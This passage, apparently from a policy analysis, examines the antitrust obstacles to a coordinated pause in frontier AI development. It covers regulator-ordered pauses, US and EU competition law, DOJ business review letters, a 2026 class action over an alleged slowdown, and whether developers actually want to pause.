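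Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the risk by committing to pause without discussing it with one another. But then A wouldn't know whether B had made the same commitment, which is what A needs to confirm.

A regulator changes the legal position most if it can order the pause. Felstead explains that obeying a binding legal duty isn't a conspiracy, so a law requiring developers to stop at a certain point would largely remove the problem. If the regulator only circulates the text and runs the registry, the developers are still making an agreement with one another. With the necessary powers, it could ask each developer privately whether it would support an order covering all four, then issue the order itself, so that developers would no longer have to rely on one another's promises. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

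US officials have been wary of antitrust exemptions but open to questions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in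 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because talking about safety is different from agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, this is a useful model for reports of incidents and weaknesses in AI models, but not necessarily for agreements about the pace of development or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" from one to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The procedure above clearly involves the first, riskier kind of agreement.

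Advance guidance would help, but only partly. Until 2024 the two agencies had joint guidelines that recognised benefits from collaboration between competitors, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan.

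Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched these letters on 8 July and on 5 August withdrew one it had issued in 1987. A developer that paused relying on a letter would therefore want the text to cover what happens if the department withdraws the letter. The letter also wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

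On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally coordinated a slowdown, making subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). That ruling doesn't show that the claim is sound, but the lawsuit shows that companies can be sued over a slowdown without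 having signed a pause agreement.

In the European Union, the equivalent rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, concludes that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or expanding. He distinguishes such talks from coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. The law could still apply to an informal pause. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the acting head of the European Commission's competition department has said, about pricing algorithms, that the Commission can act against concerted practices or information exchange without proving a formal agreement.

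The Commission hasn't offered to organise a pause either. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about pacing and that the Commission wouldn't hold such bilateral talks anyway, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. For now, developers on both sides of the Atlantic can probably share technical safety information, but they would take a serious legal risk by signing a joint pause that no government had ordered.

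### Developers that don't want to pause

Even a perfect procedure can't make a company want to pause. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* argues that companies driven by capital markets can't be relied on to regulate themselves, and that they would probably drop any contractual penalties quietly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

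Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow. If he's right, they needed assurance, which a procedure can supply. But the letter would have failed in the same way if the developers simply hadn't wanted to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down but that no company can risk slowing down alone. A company could likewise say this whether it feared that others wouldn't follow or simply didn't want to slow down.

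A conditional acceptance would help tell the two apart. In an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This comes close to a conditional commitment, but it has no date, no list of developers and no definition of a pause, so nobody can accept the same terms. If a regulator sent Anthropic and its rivals a text that would take effect only if all four accepted, each could accept without risking a pause alone. A developer that still refused could hardly say its only fear was that nobody else would sign. It could still say that it didn't trust the monitor or that its lawyers had advised against signing, and the legal advice might well be a real obstacle until governments settle the antitrust question.
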